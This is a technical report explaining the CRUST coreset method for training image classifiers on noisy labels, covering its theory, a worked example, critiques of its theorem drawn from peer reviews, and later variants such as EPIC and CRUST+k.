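# CRUST: choosing training examples by their gradients to resist wrong labels

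## Why networks learn wrong labels, and four ways to prevent it

CRUST is a method for training neural networks on data in which some of the labels are wrong. Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec introduced it at NeurIPS 2020 in *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels*. They wanted to know whether a training procedure could find the correctly labelled examples without a second network to vet them or a separate set of verified labels, and whether it could come with a proof that the network would not learn the wrong labels. CRUST trains only on a small, regularly refreshed subset of examples, those whose gradients are at the centres of clusters. The reasons for choosing these examples come from earlier work on how networks learn wrong labels and why they often learn them late.

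### Label noise and memorisation

A classifier learns from examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "dog". Label noise means wrong labels in the training set, and a clean example is one with a correct label. Experts cannot check millions of images by hand, so dataset builders pay non-expert crowd workers to label them, or search the web for a keyword and use it as the label for every result. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe both practices as popular and error-prone. Labels from experts can also be noisy. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trace much of the noise in medical data to differences between the doctors who label the images. A survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Learning from Noisy Labels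 with Deep Neural Networks*, reports that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Test sets contain errors too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten and found an average of at least 3.3% wrong labels.

For controlled experiments, researchers usually take a well-labelled dataset and corrupt some of its labels. Symmetric noise flips a label to any other class with equal probability. Asymmetric noise flips it to one particular class that resembles the true one, such as from dog to cat. In instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies with the image, which is closer to how people make mistakes. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) defines open-set noise as the case where the image belongs to none of the available classes. A quoted noise rate can be higher than the share of labels that are wrong. Ma and colleagues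 describe symmetric noise as a draw from all classes, including the true one, so a 50% rate on ten classes leaves only 45% of the labels wrong.

Large networks can fit wrong labels, even when every label is random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An Inception network, a common image classifier of the time, still reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels, but its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 categories, the network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning. With standard guards against overfitting switched on, it still fitted about 90%. So if a large network does not fit a wrong label, the reason is not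 a lack of capacity.

Yet networks often do ignore wrong labels for a while. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and trained a standard network. Early on, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but later it predicted the wrong labels it had been given.

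### Two nearly identical photographs

Part of the explanation is short enough to work by hand. Take a network with m adjustable parameters, collected in a vector W, that gives one number f(W, x) for each input x. A number also stands for each class, say +1 for dog and −1 for cat. Two objects describe the state of training on n examples:

- The residual r is the vector of differences between the network's outputs and the given labels, r = f(W, X) − y.
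- The Jacobian J is the n × m matrix with one row per example. Row i lists how much the output on example i changes with each parameter.

If the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is half the sum of the squared residuals, then its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is Jᵀr. Gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way, with a step size η:

W_new = W − η Jᵀr

A small change in the parameters changes the outputs by J times that change, so the residual follows

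r_new ≈ (I − η JJᵀ) r

The entry of JJᵀ for examples i and j measures how far a step that fits j also moves the output on i. An eigenvector of JJᵀ is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching. Each step multiplies the error along that direction by 1 − ηλ, so the error shrinks faster along eigenvectors with larger λ.

Suppose photographs A and B look almost alike and have nearly equal Jacobian rows, (1, 0) for A and (1, 0.1) for B. The rows of JJᵀ are then (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and its eigenvalues are about 2.005 and 0.005. The larger eigenvalue corresponds approximately to the direction (1, 1), in which both outputs move together, and the smaller to (1, −1), in which they move apart. The network therefore learns what the two labels share about 400 times as fast as it learns their difference. With a step size of 0.4, one step removes about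 four-fifths of a shared error, while halving an error in the difference takes about 350 steps.

Now suppose both photographs show dogs, but B is labeled "cat". To fit both labels, the network has to separate two outputs that nearly every parameter change moves together. This is slow and requires a large change in the parameters. If they start at zero, they must reach (1, 0) to fit the labels +1 and +1, but (1, −20) to fit +1 and −1.

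With only two photographs, the labels cancel out and both outputs stay near zero in the meantime. With more photographs, the majority label prevails. If ten nearly identical dogs include one labelled "cat", their average label is 0.8. All ten outputs soon settle near 0.8, so the network classifies every photograph as a dog, including the mislabelled one. It learns the wrong label only much later.

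### Where clean labels and label noise fall

*Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure* (Oymak, Fabian and colleagues, 2019) extends this picture to whole datasets. The singular values of J are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, and in real networks a few are large and most are small. The paper chooses a cut-off. Directions with singular values above it span the information space, where learning is fast, and those below it span the nuisance space, where learning is slow. In the two-photograph example, (1, 1) is information and (1, −1) is nuisance.

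They trained ResNet-20, a network with about 270,000 parameters, on 9,999 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars, aeroplanes and birds. Three outputs per photograph make about 30,000 directions, and they assigned the top 50 to the information space. They then measured how much of the label vector's length lay in that space, once with the original labels and once after changing half of them to a different class.

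| Labels | Share of length in the information space, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.724 | 0.987 |
| Half wrong | 0.587 | 0.751 |

A vector pointing in a random direction would score about 0.04, so 50 directions out of 30,000 capture far more of the clean labels than chance would. These scores are lengths. Squared lengths add up to one across the two spaces, and the squared scores after training are 97% and 56%. Wrong labels push the vector towards the nuisance space, as the theory predicts.

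The lower right-hand figure implies that some of the label noise entered the information space during training. When half the labels are wrong, the only part of the label vector that can be predicted from the true classes is the average label of each class, and with three classes that part has about 0.61 of the total length. A space of 50 directions fixed without regard to the wrong labels could hold hardly any more than that. The value before training, 0.587, is below this limit, but the value after training, 0.751, is above it, so the Jacobian must have adapted to the wrong labels over 800 epochs (passes through the data). The claim that label noise falls in the nuisance space therefore seems to describe a network early in training better than a fully trained one, which matters for CRUST because it relies on gradients throughout training.

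The test error in the same experiment fell quickly and then rose steadily, as expected, with its lowest point at epoch 100. The rise came from the nuisance space. These results cover only one small network and three classes, because finding the full spectrum of a Jacobian takes a lot of computation.

### The early-stopping theorem

If wrong labels come late, one remedy is to stop training before they arrive. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that this works under the following assumptions:

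- The inputs form K tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all members of a cluster belong to the same class.
- The numbers that stand for the classes lie between −1 and 1, at least δ apart (δ is the label margin). In each cluster, at most a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, with ρ ≤ δ/8.
- The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and training adjusts only the weights that lead into that layer, starting from random Gaussian values.
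- The hidden layer is wide. For well-separated clusters the required number of units lies between the order of K² and K⁴, whatever the number of examples.

Then, with high probability, after O(K) steps, the network's output on every input near a cluster centre is closest to the number for that input's true class. This includes the training examples with wrong labels.

The condition on ρ follows the same reasoning as the ten dogs example. Two labels differ by at most 2, so a fraction ρ of wrong labels shifts a cluster's average by at most 2ρ. The class number nearest the average is still the right one if that shift is below δ/2, which holds for any ρ under δ/4. The theorem allows only half of that, δ/8. Two classes at −1 and +1 can therefore tolerate 25% wrong labels, while ten evenly spaced classes have a margin δ of only 2/9 and can tolerate less than 3%. The theorem also requires a very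 wide network, with between ten thousand and a hundred million hidden units for 100 clusters, ignoring constant factors.

A companion theorem shows that to fit labels that differ by δ on two inputs a distance ε₀ apart, the parameters must move at least on the order of δ/ε₀ from their starting point. The two photographs above have labels that differ by 2 and rows 0.1 apart, so δ/ε₀ = 2/0.1 = 20, the same distance found there.

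In practice, early stopping works better than the theorem guarantees on easy data, but less well on harder data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues assigned half the training labels at random, stopped early, and still got close to 100% accuracy on the true labels of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the losses of clean and corrupted examples were roughly separable at 30% corruption but overlapped at 50%. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20% wrong labels. Choosing when to stop normally requires held-out examples, but *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes a way to do it without them.

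Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier on two overlapping clouds of points learns clean labels before wrong ones. The clean majority dominates the gradient at first, but its contribution shrinks as the model fits those examples, and the wrong labels then dominate. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a similar two-stage course for a two-layer convolutional network whose parameters may move far from their starting values. But the order can reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning modular arithmetic fitted the wrong labels before the clean ones, and so did a three-layer network on MNIST when every step used the whole training set. The proposed explanation is that an example with a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a clean one. Clean-first learning looks like a strong tendency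 that depends on the data and the training set-up, so methods that exploit it depend on them too.

### Four positions

Researchers have tried four approaches that go beyond early stopping, but the problem remains open in practice. Ma and colleagues tested ten methods on seven medical datasets and found that performance dropped substantially under heavy or real-world noise.

Some methods model the label noise or correct the loss for it. Patrini and colleagues proved that if we know the probability that each class is mislabelled as each other class, a corrected loss has the same minimiser on noisy data as the ordinary loss has on clean data. The result holds for any network architecture and the method discards no examples, but we have to estimate those probabilities first.

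Other methods keep all the data but limit memorisation. They rely on the network predicting the true class of many mislabelled examples early in training, and add a term to the loss to keep it close to those predictions. Selection methods favour examples that are easy for the network early in training, but Liu and colleagues argue that it learns slowly from these examples and that they may be too similar for it to generalise well.

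The argument for selecting clean examples is that a wrong label cannot mislead a network if it is never used to compute a gradient, however long training lasts. *Co-teaching* (2018) selects examples with a small loss, and *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) uses repeated cross-validation. CRUST uses the position of each example's gradient and adds the kind of theoretical guarantee that *Co-teaching* left to future work.

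Finally, a network can learn features without any labels, so that wrong labels cannot distort them. In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) proved, under assumptions about the data, that such features align the clean labels with a few large singular values. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) trained a plain linear classifier on such features, without adjusting for the noise, and achieved the best result to date on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR data with labelling errors made by people.

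## The case for training on the centres of gradient clusters

CRUST grew out of CRAIG, a method for saving computation that Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019) introduced in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*. CRAIG trains on a coreset, a small, weighted subset of the data used in place of the full dataset. Ordinary training follows the sum of the gradients of all n examples, and CRAIG searches for a few examples whose weighted gradients have nearly the same sum.

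Suppose we replace each example's gradient with that of the most similar coreset member. By the triangle inequality, the error in the summed gradient is at most the total distance between the original gradients and their replacements. The examples that minimise this total are medoids in gradient space, where each example's position is the gradient of its own loss. A medoid is the cluster member with the smallest total distance to the other members.

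On a dataset of 581,012 points, logistic regression trained on a tenth of the data, selected by CRAIG, reached a similar loss 2.5 to 4.5 times as fast as it did on the full dataset, depending on the optimiser. A small network on MNIST trained two to three times as fast when CRAIG selected a new half of the data each epoch, and it also did better on test images than a network trained on all the data.

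CRUST keeps the medoids but uses them for robustness. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues give safety as their motive. They argue that a model that has learned wrong labels could do serious harm in aircraft, autonomous cars and medical devices, and that most existing methods were heuristics without guarantees. Their experiments use only benchmark and web photographs. In an ICML workshop talk, *Data-efficient and Robust Learning from Massive Datasets*, Mirzasoleiman argued that training on a representative subset takes fewer resources and also gives a more accurate model when the labels are noisy. A later talk in UT Austin's *Seminar Series* (2023) extended the argument to data that an attacker has tampered with.

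CRAIG aims to choose a coreset that reproduces the full gradient. This can conflict with resisting wrong labels, because on noisy data those labels contribute to the full gradient. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) notes that most coreset methods assume access to labels, in many cases because they select by losses or gradients. A wrong label therefore affects which examples these methods select.

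CRUST claims that clean examples with similar gradients should form tight clusters because the information space has few dimensions, while mislabelled examples should scatter because the nuisance space has many. If this is right, a limited number of medoids will fall in the clusters and miss most of the scattered examples.

### Why not choose the best low-rank subset?

The theory of information and nuisance spaces suggests a more direct method: choose the k examples whose Jacobian rows best reproduce the whole Jacobian. Formally, this means finding the subset S that minimises

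‖Jᵀ − P_S Jᵀ‖

where P_S projects onto the space spanned by the k chosen rows. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues accept that training on such a subset would prevent overfitting, but they reject it as too expensive and unable to identify clean examples.

The method is slow partly because computing J takes a backward pass through the network for every example. Existing algorithms for choosing the rows then take time polynomial in the number of examples, the number of parameters and k, and the best subset changes with every parameter update. In the peer reviews NeurIPS published for *Coresets for Robust Training of Deep Neural Networks against Noisy Labels* (2020), one reviewer asked for a comparison with standard low-rank methods. The authors tried a greedy version with two speed-ups, using only derivatives from the last layer, but it was still too slow to finish training on CIFAR-10. The attempt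 shows only that this implementation is too slow, and it gives no accuracy to compare with CRUST's.

Even an algorithm that took no compute would not find the clean examples, because the Jacobian does not depend on the labels. A photograph's row is the same whether its label is "dog" or "cat". The gradient of the loss is that row multiplied by the residual, so it does depend on the label.

Selecting by loss gradients can separate a mislabelled photograph from its near-duplicate, which selecting by the Jacobian cannot do. The two nearly identical dog photographs from the previous section have Jacobian rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are 0.1 apart. Suppose both outputs start at zero. If both labels are "dog" (+1), the residuals are −1 and the loss gradients are (−1, 0) and (−1, −0.1), still 0.1 apart. If the second label is "cat" (−1), its gradient becomes (1, 0.1) and the distance grows to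 about 2.

### One round of CRUST

CRUST first runs every training image through the network and groups the images by predicted class. It then picks medoids from each group in proportion to the group's size. In its classification experiments, CRAIG grouped examples by their given labels instead. If the network recognises a dog mislabelled "cat", grouping by prediction puts it with the other dogs, where its gradient should stand out. Grouping also reduces the number of comparisons, because ten groups of 5,000 images have a tenth as many pairs as one group of 50,000.

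The next step is to measure distances between gradients. A full gradient has one entry per parameter, so CRUST substitutes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer. For a network that outputs class probabilities and trains on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, this is simply

g = p − y

Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y is the label as a vector with 1 for the given class and 0 for the others. With ten classes, g has ten entries, and CRUST can calculate it without a backward pass.

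The justification for using last-layer gradients in place of full gradients is an earlier finding that the last layer captures most of the variation in gradient size across examples. From this, the CRAIG paper derives that the distance between two full gradients is at most a constant times the distance between the corresponding last-layer gradients, plus another constant. *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection* (2026) still uses the approximation, for recommendation models, and reports a new empirical check of it.

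The bound loses information. Two very different photographs with the same prediction and the same label have a last-layer distance of zero, even if their full gradients differ considerably. Within a group whose predictions are nearly equal, the distance depends almost entirely on the labels, so the first medoid tends to be an image with the group's most common label. That label is correct if the network is mostly right about the group and most of the group's labels are clean. Like *Co-teaching*, CRUST therefore depends on the network learning clean labels before wrong ones.

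CRUST then looks for the set S of at most k examples that minimises the total distance from every example to its nearest member of S:

minimise Σᵢ min_{j∈S} dᵢⱼ

Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable for large datasets, so CRUST rewrites the problem as a maximisation:

maximise F(S) = Σᵢ max_{j∈S} (d₀ − dᵢⱼ)

The constant d₀ is at least as large as any distance, so F is n·d₀ minus the total distance. F is a facility-location function, named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. It has diminishing returns, so the more examples S already contains, the less a new one adds to F.

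A greedy algorithm takes advantage of this by starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding the example that raises F the most. For functions of this kind, a classical theorem guarantees that the algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible F. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues say it takes on the order of nk operations, which random sampling can reduce to the order of n.

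The 63% guarantee applies to F, not to the total distance. *Greedy bi-criteria approximations for k-medians and k-means* (2016) describes this as the typical analysis of greedy clustering, which measures how far the clustering objective has fallen from a fixed starting point. Even if a perfect coreset had a total distance of zero, the guarantee would allow greedy selection to leave an average distance of 0.37·d₀. The guarantee also concerns only how well the medoids cover the gradients, so it would hold even if every label were wrong.

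CRUST weights each medoid by the number of examples nearest to it, including the medoid itself. A medoid that represents 300 images counts 300 times as much in the gradient as one that represents only itself.

Before training, CRUST applies mixup, which means training on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels. It draws a random partner i from the cluster of medoid j and forms

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

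with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1 from a symmetric distribution. The authors give two reasons. Mixup brings the weighted gradient closer to that of the whole cluster, and it dilutes the label of a medoid that happens to be wrong. They expect some wrong medoids early in training, when gradients are spread more evenly and clusters are harder to find.

The network then trains on the mixed examples, and the process repeats with new predictions. In the experiments, CRUST chooses new medoids at the start of every epoch, because those chosen for the old parameters may no longer be central.

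Mirzasoleiman and colleagues say this is faster than training on the whole dataset. The speedup is probably modest at their usual coreset size of half the data. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, a forward pass over all the images plus training on half of them takes about five-sixths of the usual computation, not counting the greedy search.

### A worked example with five images

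The following example is this report's own. Five images all belong to class 1, and the network gives each of them the prediction (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Three have the correct label, one has the label "class 2" and one "class 3", so 40% of the labels are wrong. Their last-layer gradients are:

- (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) for each of the three clean images
- (0.8, −0.9, 0.1) for the image labelled class 2
- (0.8, 0.1, −0.9) for the image labelled class 3

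Images with the same label are at distance 0, and images with different labels are at distance √2. The total distance to the other images is 2√2 for a clean image and 4√2 for a mislabelled one, so the first medoid is clean. This medoid already coincides with every clean image, so adding a second clean one would not reduce the total distance. The second and third medoids are therefore both mislabelled images.

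| Number of medoids | Their labels | Weights | Total distance left | Wrong labels, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | class 1 | 5 | 2√2 | 0% |
| 2 | classes 1 and 2 | 4 and 1, or 3 and 2 | √2 | 20% or 40% |
| 3 | classes 1, 2 and 3 | 3, 1 and 1 | 0 | 40% |

(With two medoids, the image labelled class 3 is equally far from both, so the weights depend on how the algorithm breaks the tie.)

Three medoids restore the original label noise exactly, and their weighted gradient is (1, −0.5, −0.5), the same as for all five images. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so it lowers the network's confidence in class 1 from 80% towards 60%, the share of images with that label. A single medoid with weight 5 gives (−1, 0.5, 0.5), which raises the confidence in class 1. This makes it the best of the three coresets for robustness, although it is a poor one by CRAIG's standard because its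 gradient points the opposite way from the full gradient.

So covering the data well does not by itself exclude wrong labels. CRUST resists them only if it stops adding medoids before it reaches the mislabelled examples. Greedy selection helps because it first picks the examples that most reduce the total distance, which favours large clusters.

Mixup can also bring back some of the noise. With a single medoid, two of its four possible partners are mislabelled, and a partner contributes half of the mixed label on average, so the expected share of wrong labels is 25%. That is lower than the original 40% but higher than the 0% without mixup. With three medoids, each mislabelled image is alone in its cluster and has no other image to mix with. According to the text of the CRUST paper, partners come only from the other members of a cluster, so such an image would be left out of training. In the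 paper's pseudocode, partners come from the whole cluster, so the image would be mixed with itself and keep its wrong label.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) presents EPIC, a later method for defending against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a few training images so that the network misclassifies a chosen target. EPIC finds medoids within each labelled class, discards every medoid that represents only itself, and trains on everything else. It cut the success rate of one strong attack on CIFAR-10 from 45% to 1%, while test accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%. Poisoned images usually keep plausible labels, so this result is not direct evidence about label noise. But it does confirm that medoids can be outliers. A rule like EPIC's would remove both mislabelled images from the three-medoid coreset.

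A reviewer asked whether CRUST would overfit if k were too large. The authors replied that k should ideally not exceed the number of clean examples, and that selecting every example would lead to overfitting. This limit is necessary, since a larger coreset must contain wrong labels, but it is not sufficient. In the five-image example, three images are clean, so k = 3 is within the limit, yet two of the three medoids are mislabelled.

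Real clean images do not coincide, so a second or third clean medoid would still reduce the total distance. The number of clean medoids chosen before the first wrong one depends on how spread out the clean and mislabelled examples are. Users also need a rough idea of the noise rate to choose k. A coreset of half the data can be entirely clean if up to half the labels are wrong, but at least 60% of it must be mislabelled if 80% of the labels are wrong.

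## What the theorem proves, and whether wrong labels really scatter

CRUST's theorem tolerates a few wrong labels in the coreset. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues consider gradient descent on the squared loss over a coreset S, for a network with a single output f(W, x). As in the early-stopping theorem, each class has a number between −1 and 1, and these numbers are at least δ apart. The theorem has three conditions:

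- The Jacobian is smooth, so a change in the parameters changes it by at most a constant L times as much: ‖J(W) − J(W′)‖ ≤ L‖W − W′‖.
- The share ρ of wrong labels in the coreset is below δ/8.
- The coreset reproduces the Jacobian of the full dataset with an error of at most ε, and ε is sufficiently small.

Then, after enough steps, the output on every selected example is closest to the number for its true class. If ỹᵢ is that number and α runs over the numbers for all the classes,

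argmin_α |f(W, xᵢ) − α| = ỹᵢ for every i in S

The theorem's result also covers selected examples with wrong labels. It is only informative when the coreset contains a few of them, because any network that fits the labels of a coreset without wrong labels already satisfies it.

### Why a few wrong labels do no harm

The proof follows the label error e = y − ỹ, which is zero for every clean example. Suppose for now that the selected examples form clusters whose members have identical Jacobian rows. Each step of gradient descent then changes all outputs in a cluster by the same amount, so only the projection of the labels onto the cluster directions affects training. These directions are the vectors whose entries are equal within each cluster.

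Projecting e replaces each entry with the average over its cluster, which is at most 2ρ, as in the early-stopping theorem. Initial error that gradient descent has not yet removed adds at most another 2ρ, so every output ends within 4ρ of the true label. If ρ is below δ/8, that distance is less than δ/2, half the smallest gap between two classes, so the nearest class number is the right one.

In the earlier example of ten nearly identical dogs, ρ is 0.1 and the outputs settle near 0.8. The bound of 4ρ guarantees only that they end above 0.6, which is still much closer to +1 than to −1.

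The 2ρ step works only if ρ limits the share of wrong labels in each cluster, as it does in the definition that Li and colleagues use. A limit on the whole coreset is not enough. For example, a coreset of 1,000 images in ten equal clusters could have 20 wrong labels, or 2%, with ten classes evenly spaced from −1 to +1. If all 20 are in the cluster whose true number is −1, and their labels are +1, the average label there is −0.6. The nearest class number is −0.56, so the network would put all 100 images in the third class, although 80 are labeled as the first class and 20 as the tenth.

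Real Jacobian rows are never identical, so the theorem needs a small ε. With a positive ε, the network can still learn the differences within a cluster, but slowly. In the two-photograph example, halving that error took about 350 steps. Li and colleagues point out that a sufficiently wide network can eventually fit any set of labels, as long as no two inputs are identical. That includes a coreset with a wrong label in it. So the claim that CRUST needs no early stopping seems to depend on ε being small enough throughout training, or on new medoids replacing the old ones before the network fits the wrong labels. CRUST does replace the medoids every epoch, but the theorem covers only a single coreset.

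### How pure the coreset has to be

If C classes are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, the margin is 2/(C − 1), and ρ must be below 1/(4(C − 1)). The last column applies this to a coreset of 25,000 images, half of the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 training set.

| Classes | Margin δ | Limit on ρ | Wrong labels allowed among 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% | just under 6,250 |
| 10 | 0.222 | 2.8% | 694 |
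| 100 | 0.020 | 0.25% | 63 |

Mirzasoleiman and colleagues plotted the purity of coresets containing 30%, 50% and 70% of the data, with half of the labels wrong. They told the reviewers that CRUST identified almost 95% of the clean examples. This can't refer to the smallest coreset, which could hold only 60% of them. If the coreset with half the data contains 95% of the clean examples, 5% of its labels are wrong. Random selection would leave 50% wrong, but 5% is still nearly twice the theorem's limit for ten classes, and the theorem would cover it only if there were five classes or fewer.

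A coreset with 70% of the data is much further from the limit. Even if it contained every clean example, 28.6% of its labels (20 of every 70) would be wrong, which is too many for two classes. When 80% of all labels are wrong, at least 60% of the labels in a coreset of half the data are wrong, which exceeds every limit in the table. The theorem therefore cannot explain the gains the CRUST paper reports at that noise level.

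The limits are probably too strict, because they come from placing the classes on a line. Suppose instead that the network has one output per class, with a target of 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. In a cluster with a fraction ρ of wrong labels, the average target is 1 − ρ for the true class and at most ρ for any other. The true class therefore has the highest average target whenever ρ is below 50%, however many classes there are. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine other classes, this holds until ρ reaches 90%.

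This calculation is for an ideal cluster and is not a theorem about CRUST, but it suggests why a coreset with 60% wrong labels could still be useful. If the wrong labels are spread across different classes, the correct label can be the most common one without being a majority. This protection comes from averaging, and ordinary training has it too before the model starts to memorise.

### What the theorem takes for granted

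The theorem assumes that only a small share of the coreset's labels are wrong, and its proof does not show that medoids have correct labels. In their response to the reviewers, the authors said their main contribution was showing that "for any dataset" clean examples cluster in gradient space, and that the medoids therefore have clean labels. This cannot be literally true, because CRUST works from the images and the given labels, which are compatible with different true labels. If every dog photograph were labeled "cat" and every cat photograph "dog", the gradients would form the same clusters as if those labels were correct. In the previous section's five-image example, a milder case, two of the three medoids have wrong labels although most of the labels are correct.

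The conclusion also applies only to the selected training examples. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues defer the proof that the network generalises to new images. In this respect the theorem is weaker than Li and colleagues' theorem, which covers any input close enough to a cluster centre.

The theorem also covers only squared loss, while the experiments use cross-entropy. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether squared loss would perform well with a very large number of classes, where the margin might disappear. The authors answered that squared loss only makes the analysis easier, and that CRUST needs a few clean examples in every class and a larger coreset when there are more classes. The same reviewer asked how the method relates to the small-batch training that people use in practice. Another reviewer wanted the authors to make clear that their case for mixup was a theoretical argument, not a rigorous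 proof.

In the version of the abstract listed with the NeurIPS proceedings, the authors write that gradient descent on the subsets "cannot overfit the noisy labels, without regularization or early stopping". In the paper itself and on the NeurIPS poster page, they write "do not overfit" and don't mention regularisation or early stopping. The weaker wording is closer to what they proved, but both versions leave out the condition on purity.

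The most serious theoretical objection in the reviews was about originality. Reviewer 1 wrote that the proofs "heavily rely on the techniques" of Li and colleagues, even though the paper called earlier techniques limited, and asked for a proper comparison. The authors agreed that their analysis of the residuals is similar, but argued that the earlier result needs clustered inputs and one particular kind of network, while theirs holds for any dataset and any deep network. The reviewer then updated the score. In the published NeurIPS meta-review, the area chair judged that the analysis "significantly relaxes the assumption" of the earlier work and recommended acceptance.

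Both the reviewer and the area chair have a point. The theorem does apply to more kinds of network. But Li and colleagues derive an approximately low-rank Jacobian from their assumptions about the inputs, while CRUST's theorem assumes the coreset already approximates the Jacobian well and is nearly clean. The theorem thus replaces assumptions about the data and the network with assumptions about how well the selection has worked. Whether those hold is an empirical question that depends mostly on whether wrong labels scatter.

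### When wrong labels scatter

The purity plot is the most direct evidence that wrong labels scatter. If mislabelled examples were as tightly clustered as clean ones, CRUST could hardly have raised the share of correct labels from 50% to about 95%.

EPIC, the later defence against data poisoning, gives indirect support for the idea that wrong labels scatter. Yang and colleagues looked for the effective poisons, meaning the smallest set of poisoned images that could make an attack succeed. When a network was trained from scratch, only about 8% of 500 poisons were effective. Early in training, their gradients moved away from those of their own class and towards those of the target's class. Each poison started from a different image and its gradient took a different path, so the effective poisons were isolated from their class and from one another. The ineffective poisons stayed with their class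 and formed larger clusters.

Removing the examples with the highest loss or lowest confidence did not eliminate the effective poisons and discarded more clean images. So the position of an example's gradient can reveal harm that its loss does not. But an attacker had optimised these images, whereas a crowd worker who chooses the wrong label does so by mistake. Yang and colleagues also note that an attacker who knew about EPIC would try to make effective poisons that cluster. They expect this to be difficult, but ordinary labelling errors can cluster by themselves.

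The last-layer gradient is g = p − y. If the network confidently recognises 100 photographs as dogs, those labelled "dog" have gradients near zero. Those labelled "cat" all have nearly the same gradient, with an entry near 1 for dog and near −1 for cat, which is about √2 away from the clean ones. In the space that CRUST uses, mislabelled examples like these therefore scatter only to the extent that their wrong labels differ from one another.

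With 50% symmetric noise and ten classes, the 50 mislabelled dogs split into nine groups of five or six. With 40% asymmetric noise, the 40 mislabelled dogs form a single group, next to 60 clean dogs. Once the greedy algorithm has chosen a clean medoid, adding a medoid labelled "cat" reduces the total distance by about 40√2, or 57. Under symmetric noise, adding a medoid from one of the small groups reduces it by only about 8. Clean dogs vary somewhat in practice, so adding another clean medoid may well reduce the distance by more than 8, but it is unlikely to reduce it by more than 57.

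### When wrong labels share a direction

CRUST nevertheless works under some asymmetric noise. In *LNL+K*, Wang and Plummer (2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 after swapping 40% of the labels in pairs of similar classes, such as trucks and cars. It reached 89.4% accuracy on test images, against 77.2% for ordinary training. At this noise level, most labels in each class are still correct, so the largest cluster is still the right one.

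Wang and Plummer then removed that majority. In what they call dominant noise, images from half of the classes are mislabeled as belonging to the other half, but never the reverse. A class can then contain more wrong labels than right ones, all from known sources. They had biological experiments in mind, where scientists label cells by the drug they received. Many drugs have little effect, so most cells with a given label may look like untreated cells.

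Wang and Plummer modified CRUST for this setting by using information about where the errors come from, and called the result CRUST+k. Suppose that images labelled "cat" are often dogs. CRUST+k pools the images with either label and computes all their gradients as if every label were "dog". If an image labelled "cat" falls in the cluster that CRUST selects for dogs, CRUST+k treats its label as wrong. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with 80% dominant noise. Purity is what they call precision.

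| Method | Purity of the selection | Share of clean examples found | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUST | 72.3% | 36.2% | 65.8% |
| CRUST+k | 87.7% | 99.0% | 80.5% |

The difference in the middle column is partly due to how many images each method selected, which can be calculated from the purity and the share of clean examples found. CRUST chose half as many images as there were clean ones, so it could not have found more than 50% of them. CRUST+k chose more than twice as many as CRUST. Its gain in purity is better evidence of improved selection, since a larger selection usually contains a higher share of errors. At 50% dominant noise, CRUST reached 80.5% accuracy, five points below ordinary training, and CRUST+k reached 87.2%.

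These figures may not apply exactly to the original CRUST, because Wang and Plummer describe it as comparing gradients within each given label, while the original groups images by predicted class. Grouping by label is a particular handicap here, because if most of the images labelled "cat" are dogs, the largest cluster among them is dogs.

Knowing the source of the errors did not always help. It lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise. But on BBBC036, a set of cell images covering 100 treatments, CRUST+k was the only method that beat ordinary training, with 65.1% against 63.5%. This knowledge seems most useful where wrong labels outnumber correct ones and the assumption behind CRUST fails outright.

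### Mislabelled examples that look right

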